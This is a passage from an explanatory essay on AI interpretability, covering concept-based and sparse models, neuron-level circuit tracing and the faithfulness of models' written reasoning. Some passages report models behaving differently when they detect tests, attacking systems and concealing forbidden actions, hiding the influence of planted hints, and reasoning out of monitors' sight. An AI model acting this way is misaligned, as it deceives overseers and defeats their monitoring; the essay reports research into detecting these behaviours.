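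None of this helps much with photographs, since a rule about a single pixel means nothing. Rudin noted that experts explain what they see in a picture by pointing to parts of it, and prototype networks imitate this. During training, the network picks out patches of training photographs as prototypes of a class, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow. It then scores how closely parts of a new photograph resemble each species' prototypes, and chooses the species with the highest total. If the head, throat and feathers have similarities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 to the sparrow prototypes, and all three count equally, the sparrow's total is 2.2. The network actually decides by this comparison, but a deep network still calculates the similarities, so a person can see which patches it treats as alike, but not why.

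Concept bottleneck models use named concepts in place of patches. One part of the model estimates how strongly each concept is present, and another part predicts the answer from those estimates alone. For a knee X-ray, the estimates might be 0.8 for bone spurs and 0.6 for a narrowed joint. If the model multiplies these by weights of 2 and 3 and adds the results, the severity score is 3.4. A radiologist who sees no spurs can set that concept to zero, which lowers the score to 1.8.

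*Concept Layers* (2025) lists the difficulties of obtaining the concepts: training usually requires data with every concept labelled, a set of concepts chosen for one task may not suit another, and choosing them takes either experts or another language model, which is itself a black box. If the set omits something relevant, the model loses accuracy. Some designs add a side channel for whatever the concepts miss, but then part of the answer bypasses the readable concepts.

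Information can also leak through the concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The label would mislead readers even though the model's arithmetic was correct. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes replacing the list of concepts with a written description of the image and keeping the two stages independent, so that only the description can pass between them.

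### Does readability cost accuracy?

Rudin calls it a myth that models get harder to read as they get more accurate, at least for tables whose columns mean something, such as age, debt or number of arrests. Many researchers assume this trade-off exists, and the US defence research agency DARPA illustrated it with a chart. Rudin pointed out that the chart had no units on its axes and no data behind it.

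Rudin's counterexamples vary in strength. The tie with COMPAS is weaker evidence than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, so it doesn't show what an opaque learned model can do. A project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid is better evidence. Algorithms differed by at most 1% on the same fixed dataset, but being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed just as well on FICO's data, and an additive model by Rudin's own team won a prize. Rudin also cites work on medical records in which logistic regression, which uses a simple weighted sum, matched deep neural networks.

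Several of these results come from Rudin's own projects, and people who believe in readable models presumably work harder at building them. Rudin complains of the opposite bias in other researchers' work. Journals and conferences tend to reject papers that report little or no improvement, so researchers have a reason to tune their new method more carefully than the simple one it has to beat.

Ties are also likely because accuracy can only be measured approximately. If a model is right about 70% of 1,000 people, chance in the choice of those people shifts the figure by about 1.4 percentage points either way, so the model is hard to distinguish from one that scores 69%. Many models may fall within that margin, including trees, point scores and neural networks that disagree about particular people. Rudin calls them the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts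 of the same event, and argues that a large enough set probably contains a readable model.

This is a good reason to look, but it doesn't prove that the search will succeed. The argument seems most convincing where outcomes are hard to predict, as with future arrests, because no model does very well and many do about equally badly. Having so many similarly accurate models also makes decision trees unstable, since a small change in the data can produce a completely different tree. Rudin sees this as an advantage because an expert can choose the most sensible of several equally accurate trees, but not everyone in the field agrees.

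Rudin accepts that the choice of algorithm matters more when the inputs are raw pixels or sounds, but reports that prototype networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021) agree that complex models are often little more accurate on structured data, such as a modest number of patient records. However, they expect readable models to be noticeably less accurate on images and genetic sequences, and point out that insisting on such models would mean giving up deep learning.

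Babic and colleagues think whether to use a readable model depends on the decision being made. They think accuracy matters more than understanding for a neural network that detects more than 15 kinds of abnormal heart rhythm. If a program decided which patients got scarce dialysis machines, they would want a readable model from the start, even a less accurate one, because people should be able to see in advance how the rules treat them.

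Rudin gives a commercial reason why courts pay for opaque models even though readable ones are so often good enough: a company can charge for a secret program but not for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin suggested forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder version would require anyone introducing a black box to report how well readable methods perform on the same task.

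### When a tree is too big to read

A decision tree isn't always readable. Some trees are too large to take in, and even a small one is unreadable if its questions concern something like "component 17", a quantity that another program computed and nobody can interpret.

Both points are correct, and Rudin's position allows for them. CORELS penalizes length for this reason, and Rudin makes claims about accuracy only for inputs that mean something to people. Rudin also argues that no single definition of an interpretable model can fit all fields. The police in North Rhine-Westphalia therefore can't make their forecasts readable just by choosing trees, because readability also depends on how many questions the trees contain and what those questions are about.

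Still, a single case is easy to trace even through a big tree. A balanced tree with about a million endpoints reaches an answer in 20 questions, whereas in a typical neural network a large share of the weights can affect every answer. Rudin makes a similar point about loans. A model might refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred conditions, such as a recent missed payment combined with a high proportion of late accounts. A refused applicant needs to see only the condition that applied, which is a complete and true reason for the refusal. Explaining an approval takes the whole list, because an approved applicant must have met none of the conditions. An official who wants to know how the model treats debt in general would also have to read the whole list.

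### Language models with readable parts

Readable models struggle most with language. The simple models above were never good enough for complicated language tasks, according to Gao, Meng and colleagues, and researchers have tried most of the newer readable designs only at small or moderate size. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), another survey, reports that such models typically do worse than black boxes on large, complex tasks.

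A company called Guide Labs has tried a larger one. Its announcement, Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), introduced a model with eight billion parameters, trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. An ordinary language model turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, and its last layer turns that list into a score for every possible token. Steerling-8B has an extra layer in between, which rewrites the list as a sum of concepts. The last layer only multiplies and adds, so each token's score splits exactly:

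score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

Up to 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each prediction. The named concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, which the company built by having another language model tag 44 million passages and then grouping the tags. Madsen and colleagues tested whether people could recognize these concepts by showing annotators only the words most associated with each of 100 concepts. Annotators thought the words formed a recognizable concept in 55% of responses and found them incoherent in 17%.

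By the company's measure, concepts, including unnamed ones, account for about 88% of the prediction. In smaller trials, Madsen and colleagues tried removing the remainder so that everything would pass through concepts. They kept it because the model lost too much ability without it.

The table gives average scores, in percent, for Steerling-8B and open models of similar size. The scores for the basic versions cover seven tests, and those for the versions trained to follow instructions cover a different set of six.

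| Model | Basic version | Instruction-following version |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

These are Guide Labs' own comparisons, and they don't show how much of the gap is due to readability. The other models had 2 to 16 times as much computation in training, and Madsen and colleagues also blame some of their own choices, such as including too little mathematics and code in the main training data. For a fairer test, they trained smaller models of the same design with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computation. The layer reduced performance by a small amount that stayed the same as scale increased. It also makes up a smaller share of larger models, falling from about 89% of the parameters in a model of 10 million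 to about 4% in Steerling-8B. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) describes several small concept-based language models, with 4.9 to 9.8 million parameters compared with 4.2 million for the ordinary version. Nobody has shown that the performance loss stays the same in a model like Kimi K3, which is 350 times the size of Steerling-8B.

A forum commenter on *Steerling-8B* objects that training a model to match labelled concepts may only make it look readable, without the concepts really affecting its decisions. The exact split addresses part of this objection, because changing a concept's value does change the scores, but it doesn't guarantee that the label describes all the information the concept carries. The layers that decide which concepts are present are also as opaque as those of any other language model. Madsen and colleagues say their guarantee is "not a global claim about every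 neuron or attention head".

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI have tried to make those inner layers readable too. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections for a person to follow.

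The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could without spoiling its performance. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than the part left in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. The part that handles quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later component copies that information to the end of the text. The researchers also found that a model keeps track of nested brackets by averaging over all the text so far. They correctly predicted that a very long list would cause it to make mistakes.

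*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can explain many of the individual nonzero weights in a sparse model, which is not true of ordinary models. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao, Rajaram and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They consider it infeasible to build a leading model this way.

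## Reading the mechanisms inside a neural network

Nobody can yet build a leading model out of parts that people can understand, so some researchers try to work out how the ordinary networks that companies already use compute their answers. They call this work mechanistic interpretability. Its main justification is that a model's answers alone don't show how it reached them.

Suppose a language model correctly answers that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas. It may have combined two facts, that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, or it may have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin from its training text. Both mechanisms give the same answer here, but they could give different answers for a small Texan town that the training text rarely mentions. Testers can't try every input the model will receive. Someone who knew the mechanism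 could predict the model's answers to untested inputs. The toy lending neuron is a very simple example, since its weights of 1 and −2 determine its response to every possible applicant.

Behaviour is even weaker evidence when a model can recognize a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misbehaviour on Anthropic's usual tests. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), the model had simply become much better at noticing the tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass. Anthropic's researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed between a prompt about being in a test and a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted that difference from the model's activity as it ran, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%.

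The field's founders hoped for much more than this. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous blogger testingthewaters (2026) quotes an early paper in which Nelson Elhage and others compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. They thought this might explain known safety problems, uncover new ones and perhaps even anticipate problems in models that did not yet exist.

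### Neurons and superposition

A language model turns each token of its prompt into a long list of numbers, and every layer adds something to that list. One part of the layer, the attention mechanism, brings in information from other tokens. The other part is a block of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

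where rᵢ is the running total after layer i, aᵢ is what attention adds and mᵢ is what the neurons add. A neuron's activation is the number it produces for a given input. The neuron multiplies a fixed list of its own by this number and adds the result to the total. It therefore always moves the total along the same line, but by a varying amount.

Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, which made it hard to describe what a model was doing by listing its active neurons. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The most famous one, as Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), was in an early image-recognition model called InceptionV1 and responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) judged that the individual neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding". In that study of a small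 language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the person rating it could not form any hypothesis about what it did.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. Two neurons are enough to show how this could work. Treat their activations as a point on a plane, and let each of three concepts move the point in a different direction, 120 degrees apart:

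A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer measures how strongly a concept is present by multiplying each of the point's two coordinates by the concept's matching coordinate, adding the results and replacing a negative sum with zero. If only A is present, the sums are 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so all three readings are correct. If A and B are both present, the point is (0.5, 0.87) and the readings for A and B are only 0.5 each. But if each concept appears in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more appear together in only about 0.03%. The network can therefore store an extra concept with only occasional mistakes. *A technical primer on mechanistic interpretability* says that real networks can likewise avoid a loss in performance as long as each concept is rarely active. With thousands of neurons, there is room for far more directions that barely interfere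 with one another.

A researcher who looked only at the first of these two neurons would see it respond to all three concepts. But a neuron can also respond to several concepts without superposition, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways this can happen. In the simplest, two neurons represent two concepts that lie along the diagonals (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both concepts, even though there are enough neurons for both concepts and the concepts don't interfere.

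### Sparse autoencoders

If concepts are in superposition, researchers have to separate them before they can read anything. The usual tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that they train on the activations of the first. It rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list of feature strengths f, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild x from f:

f = ReLU(W₁(x − b) + c)

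x̂ = W₂f + b

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the basic version, training makes the following total as small as possible:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term is the error in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, and a larger λ leads to fewer active features. The directions in W₂ all have the same length, since otherwise training could lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions and shrinking the strengths.

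The penalty makes the autoencoder learn concepts instead of copying the neurons. If only concept C is present in the example above, the point is (−0.5, −0.87). An autoencoder whose features each move a single neuron up or down can rebuild this point perfectly, but it needs two features with a total strength of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. An autoencoder that has learned the direction of C needs only one feature with a strength of 1, so its penalty is smaller.

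After training the autoencoder, researchers look at the texts that activate each feature most strongly and give it a name, such as "Texas". These features look much easier to name than the neurons did, but they belong to the autoencoder's approximation of the model. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* estimated in 2024 that replacing a language model's activations at a single layer with an autoencoder's version of them usually made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth as much computation. Tracing a computation through many layers takes many autoencoders, which may make the predictions even worse. An autoencoder can also split one concept among several features, or leave gaps in a general feature where a more specific one activates instead, so even a sensible name may be wrong about particular cases.

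### Tracing a circuit from Dallas to Austin

A circuit is a small set of a model's components, and the connections between them, that accounts for a particular behaviour. The components can be neurons or autoencoder features. To test whether a component affects the output, researchers change its activation, let the rest of the model run as usual, and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. They need this test because a neuron might be active whenever a prompt mentions a Texan city and still have no effect on the answer.

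In 2025 Jack Lindsey and other researchers at Anthropic used this approach on the question about Dallas. They replaced the neurons of a Claude model with learned features and traced which features influenced which. The word "Dallas" activated features for Texas, and the word "capital" activated features that favoured the names of capitals. Together, these activated features that favoured "Austin", the model's answer. The prompt didn't contain the word "Texas", so the model had supplied the intermediate step itself.

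To test this account, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, without changing the prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the answer depended on the state, because a direct association between Dallas and Austin would not by itself explain the switch to California's capital. That association may still have contributed to the original answer. Arora and colleagues later found a similar circuit in the neurons of a different model, Llama 3.1 8B. Small sets of neurons carried out particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

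Interventions can also measure how much of a behaviour a circuit explains. Let m be the model's preference for the right answer over a particular wrong one. To switch off a component, researchers often set its activation to its average over many texts, which removes whatever it had to do with this prompt. Arora and colleagues use two scores:

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

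completeness = [m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(whole model) − m(nothing)]

Here m(nothing) is the preference with all the components switched off. If m(nothing) is 0 and the preference is 4 for the whole model, 3.8 for the circuit alone and 0.2 for everything else, then faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness so, confusingly, a low completeness score is good.

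The results are not always this easy to interpret. When researchers switch off one component, others sometimes compensate, so the output barely changes even though that component was responsible for it in the intact model. Different circuits can also pass the same test, a problem that a later section discusses.

### Did researchers give up on neurons too soon?

Until recently, most researchers tracing detailed circuits in language models used learned features because they believed neurons were too muddled. In 2026, several groups challenged this belief.

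Arora and colleagues tested it with grammar. Llama 3.1 8B had to continue phrases such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the right verb is "does", although the nearest noun is plural and would take "do". They paired each phrase with a version that switched the subject between singular and plural. They ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the difference between the two versions, at first using Integrated Gradients with neurons in place of pixels and the paired phrase as the baseline. Then they switched off all but the top-ranked neurons and checked the result on new phrases.

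Earlier comparisons between neurons and features used the output of a whole block of neurons, after the block had mixed their contributions. When Arora and colleagues measured each neuron before this mixing, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. They also ranked neurons with a more accurate method that needed one pass back through the network instead of ten. About 200 of the model's almost 460,000 neurons then gave nearly perfect scores for faithfulness and completeness. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no smaller. This removes one of the main reasons for training autoencoders, at least for the task of choosing between two forms of a verb in sentences built from four templates. It doesn't show that people can understand what each of the 200 neurons does.

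Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, makes that stronger claim. Cammarata helped find some of the original evidence for superposition in InceptionV1, and now thinks researchers misread it. In one famous circuit, a car concept seemed to be spread across unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. But Cammarata found that no later neuron used that combination. The neuron that responded to both cats and cars apparently detected a V shape they share.

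The last layer of InceptionV1 was especially hard to interpret, which Cammarata attributes to ordinary faults in the network's design. With later design improvements, but the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The superposition hypothesis predicts that smaller networks pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Instead, their neurons covered broader concepts, such as cars in general, where larger networks had separate neurons for different kinds of car. This is the best evidence in the essay because the two explanations predict different results, and Cammarata could compare them in otherwise similar networks.

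The evidence from language models is less direct. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats these two "poles" separately. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata says many neurons only seem to have unrelated jobs because those jobs grew out of a single one. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

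This history makes sense once someone has told it, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably call it polysemantic. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job and on how many of the neuron's weaker activations one includes. Predictions are a better test than labels because a determined reader can find something in common between almost any two things.

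In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Another model, given only a description, could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because most random text has little to do with the subject of a given neuron, such as Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents also wrote texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

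Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, reached similar conclusions by a different method in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what a neuron adds to the running total as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B was active for a prompt about a password-cracking program and for another about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it raised the score of "John", for John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. An automatic description of what activated the neuron had not mentioned "John".

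Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's contribution also meant roughly the same thing in most layers. Changing a single fact usually required changing many neurons, but these were generally related to the fact. Shone and Dunlap read the contributions with the J-lens, a tool that estimates how a small change inside the model affects its later output, averaged over many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions in those texts contribute very noisy measurements that corrupt the average, and they offer an improved version of the tool.

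### What the critics say

Goodfire also argued that neurons are easy to study because few of them matter at any one time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only some of these groups. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts, and the model's average prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. At one second per neuron, examining 286,000 neurons would take more than three days. The number also rose in the other three families,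 by factors ranging from 1.4 in Granite to about six in Qwen3. Tigges and colleagues had left out the one expert in Goodfire's own model that processes every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons that remained under Goodfire's rule rose from 7.8% to about 18%.

An average can also hide the rare, dangerous behavior that a safety researcher wants to find. If a model behaved dangerously on one prompt in a million, the neurons responsible would have almost no effect on its average error. The strongest argument for mechanistic interpretability was that it could reveal what a model would do in untested cases, but an explanation that leaves out the weakest 92% of activations is least reliable in those cases.

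Other researchers objected to the conclusions people drew from Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report based on coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, includes three responses. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how the top models work inside, and complained that the essay gave the public an unrealistic impression of the field. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata replied that some people had taken the claims too far, and that it was still unclear how much combinations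 of neurons matter.

"A hunch" seems a reasonable description of the 90% figure when Cammarata published it, but unfair to the experiments on InceptionV1. Hilton's number is hard to assess because there is no agreed way to measure understanding as a percentage. Both could be right, because Cammarata's figure is about how many neurons have a function that people can name, while Hilton's is about how much of the computation people understand. Llama 3.1 8B has about 100 billion pairs of neurons in different layers, and labeling each neuron doesn't explain how any of these pairs interact. Correct labels for 90% of the neurons would be a good start on explaining a network, but most of the work would remain.

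The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire in 2026 about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The money at stake makes outside replications such as inneratom-ai's more valuable, though it is no reason to reject the results. inneratom-ai plans to test the 90% figure next.

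### Why two leading teams changed course

One of the best-known teams in the field had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks before this dispute began. In September 2025 the podcast host Robert Wiblin introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that the most ambitious version of the project was "probably dead", because Nanda saw no way to understand deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. That December, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they would work on narrower safety problems and judge their methods by how well they worked on those problems.

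Disappointment with sparse autoencoders was a major reason for the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them, at first trying to reduce the error in rebuilding activations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the announcement, Nanda admitted to having learned little in the first half of that year. Nobody knew how small the error had to be, or what a smaller one would allow them to do. The team learned more when it tried the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, the researchers expected a detector built from a few readable features to work better than an ordinary one on unfamiliar data, but it mostly didn't. Even with Claude Sonnet 4.5, autoencoders did no better than subtracting the difference between two prompts.

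Nanda and colleagues also list obstacles that better autoencoders might not remove, including self-repair and superposition, especially if a concept is spread over several layers. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning, use software tools and respond to the results, so a single pass through the network can't explain much of what they do. If Cammarata is right about superposition, it is a much smaller obstacle than Nanda and colleagues thought, but the others remain, which may be why Nanda was not more impressed.

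The team still expects a good deal from looking inside models. Autoencoders are good for finding explanations that researchers hadn't thought of, and have helped to uncover a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model. When researchers already know what they are looking for, simpler tools usually work better. Nanda's example of a suitable problem is a model that puts a serious security flaw into important monitoring code. Its developers would need to know whether the model was confused or had done it deliberately, and they could find out without understanding the whole network. The team doesn't rule out complete reverse-engineering, which it calls one bet among several.

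Some researchers think this is short-sighted. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* argued that people can almost never say in advance how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers judge work on a model's internals by whether it beats methods that ignore those internals, the projects that do will survive whether or not they increase anyone's understanding. Both objections have some force, but the first gives no way to tell a slow breakthrough from a dead end, and the DeepMind team had just spent months unable to tell which it was working on.

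Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the team had mainly aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of model behaviour at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey's reasons are mostly about urgency, whereas the DeepMind announcement focuses on slow progress. Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know what led to this. Lindsey also expects such problems to become harder to catch by reading what models write, as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

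Anthropic therefore wants methods that monitor a model's activations directly, trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, and predict how training will change a model. Neurons may be useful for this even if nobody ever understands a whole network. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested neurons in open models in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, and found that they generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, and neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that other researchers had hidden in a model. Neurons also helped show that most of the methods tested for making a model "unlearn" hazardous knowledge seemed only to hide it.

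### What success would achieve

Mechanistic interpretability is more likely to meet the demand for complete faithfulness than the other three demands on a universal method. It describes the computation itself, and researchers can use interventions to find out when their description is wrong. A readable account of a large network would still have to leave things out, but someone who understood the mechanism would know what was missing and when it mattered.

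Reading a network's mechanisms would probably not work for every model. Unlike LIME or Kernel SHAP, it requires access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. As testingthewaters points out, nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether the recent results on neurons apply to those laboratories' unpublished designs. Researchers would also have to adapt their tools to any new kind of network. They could still divide the system into parts and test what each one does, but those parts might not include neurons or attention mechanisms.

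A successful account of a circuit could support several simpler explanations, but it wouldn't replace them, because not every audience could use it. Someone who has been refused a loan can't do much with a list of 200 neurons. But an expert who understood the circuit could check whether "your debt was too high" was the real reason, and could tell a regulator whether the same mechanism would treat other applicants unfairly.

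Researchers don't yet agree enough about mechanistic interpretability for it to become an accepted standard. In 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a joint survey by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many other institutions, described the field's unsolved problems. Late in 2026, researchers were still arguing about whether to study neurons or learned features. A hospital or court that wanted to require a mechanistic explanation would first have to decide which components the explanation should describe.

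## Asking language models to explain themselves

Language is the only form of explanation that every audience can use. A doctor, a patient or a regulator can question a language model in their own words and ask again if the answer is unclear, which they can't do with a heat map. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text may record how they reached the answer. If these accounts were true, they would come closer than any other kind of explanation to serving every audience.

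Not every model can explain itself in words. A network that only outputs a cancer risk can't, and a chatbot asked to explain that network's score has to guess unless it also gets evidence about the network. A language model can explain its own behaviour before or after it answers, or a second model can explain it, and what would make the explanation true is different in each case.

### Before the answer, after it, or from another model

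A language model writes one token at a time, and everything it has written so far is part of its input for the next one. Suppose it has to multiply 17 by 24 and first writes that 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68. It can then get 408 by adding the two results. These written steps, called a chain of thought, are part of the calculation. They are a true explanation if the answer depends on them and they leave out nothing that mattered to it. But a model that can multiply 17 by 24 in a single pass through its layers doesn't need the steps, and might still answer 408 if somebody changed the 68 to 86.

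An explanation that a user requests after the model has answered can't have contributed to the answer. The model's input now includes the question, the answer and the request, and the model continues this text in whatever way its training makes likely. Because its training text contains many explanations by people, it can produce a plausible one regardless of how it reached the answer. The explanation can still be true, because the attention mechanism can draw on the activations (the numbers inside the network) from when the model was processing the question. But it would be true only by luck unless it depended on those activations, so that a different calculation would have led to a different explanation.

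Researchers can also train a second language model to read the first one's activations and answer questions about them. The second model's answers are true explanations only if it gets them from the activations rather than by guessing, and if the first model used the information the second one finds.

### Planted hints

To test whether a chain of thought leaves out something important, researchers add something to the prompt that is likely to change the answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions it. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early experiment in which Turpin and colleagues showed models multiple-choice examples whose correct answer was always the first option, and the models followed the pattern. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues put hints about the answer in the prompts of models that reason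 in writing. According to the survey, the models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their chains of thought.

*Lie to Me* (2026) ran a larger version of the test, giving 498 questions to 12 models, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. It counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the answer the hint pointed to. This happened in 10,276 of the 35,856 runs with hints, or about 29%. Two independent systems then checked the reasoning in those runs alone for any mention of the hint. The method's main strength is that it doesn't rely on the model's own account of whether a hint influenced it. It probably counts a few hints as influential when they weren't, since a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs.

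The hint may also appear in the reasoning and disappear from the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives these results for 10,506 cases in which a hint influenced an open-weight model:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

The reasoning mentioned the hint in about 88% of cases, but the final answer mentioned it in only about 33%, so someone who read just the answers would miss the hint's influence most of the time. The 88% figure probably overstates how often the reasoning was truthful, because a keyword was enough to count as a mention. A chain of thought could note the hint, give unrelated reasons for choosing the hinted answer, and still be counted.

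*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports a much lower rate: models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. This figure includes trials in which the hint could have influenced the answer but may not have, and a model that ignored a hint had little reason to mention it. Warning models about monitoring made no significant difference, but an explicit instruction raised the rate to 100%. When asked afterwards, the models confirmed having seen the hint in 99.4% of the original trials. However, the hint was still in the prompt, and confirming that it was there is much easier than working out whether it changed the answer.

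In medicine, even a correct hint that raises a model's accuracy can be a problem. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a study of commercial models, adds hints to medical questions, some correct and some wrong, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." If the model uses the hint but its explanation mentions only the patient's symptoms, a doctor can't tell that the answer came from the prompt. In a hospital, the hint might be an earlier doctor's guess in the notes, and the model would be repeating that guess instead of giving an independent second opinion.

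These tests may make written reasoning look less faithful than it usually is, because a hint lets a model skip the problem altogether. When a model can't reach the answer without writing out the steps, its chain of thought is more likely to be part of the computation that produces the answer.

### What newer models can do without writing

In December 2026, Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than previous Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning in its chain of thought. This also matters for the general public, because Claude Fable 5.2 is available to everyone, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes it as the same underlying model with extra safeguards.

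OpenAI found a similar trend in its own models. It measures "monitorability", or how well people can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. This is a weaker requirement than faithfulness, since a chain of thought could leave out a great deal and still reveal a harmful plan. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. Astra's system card, as reported in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, calls the decrease "substantial" and says that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths. The gap is therefore not only due to one model writing less than the other.

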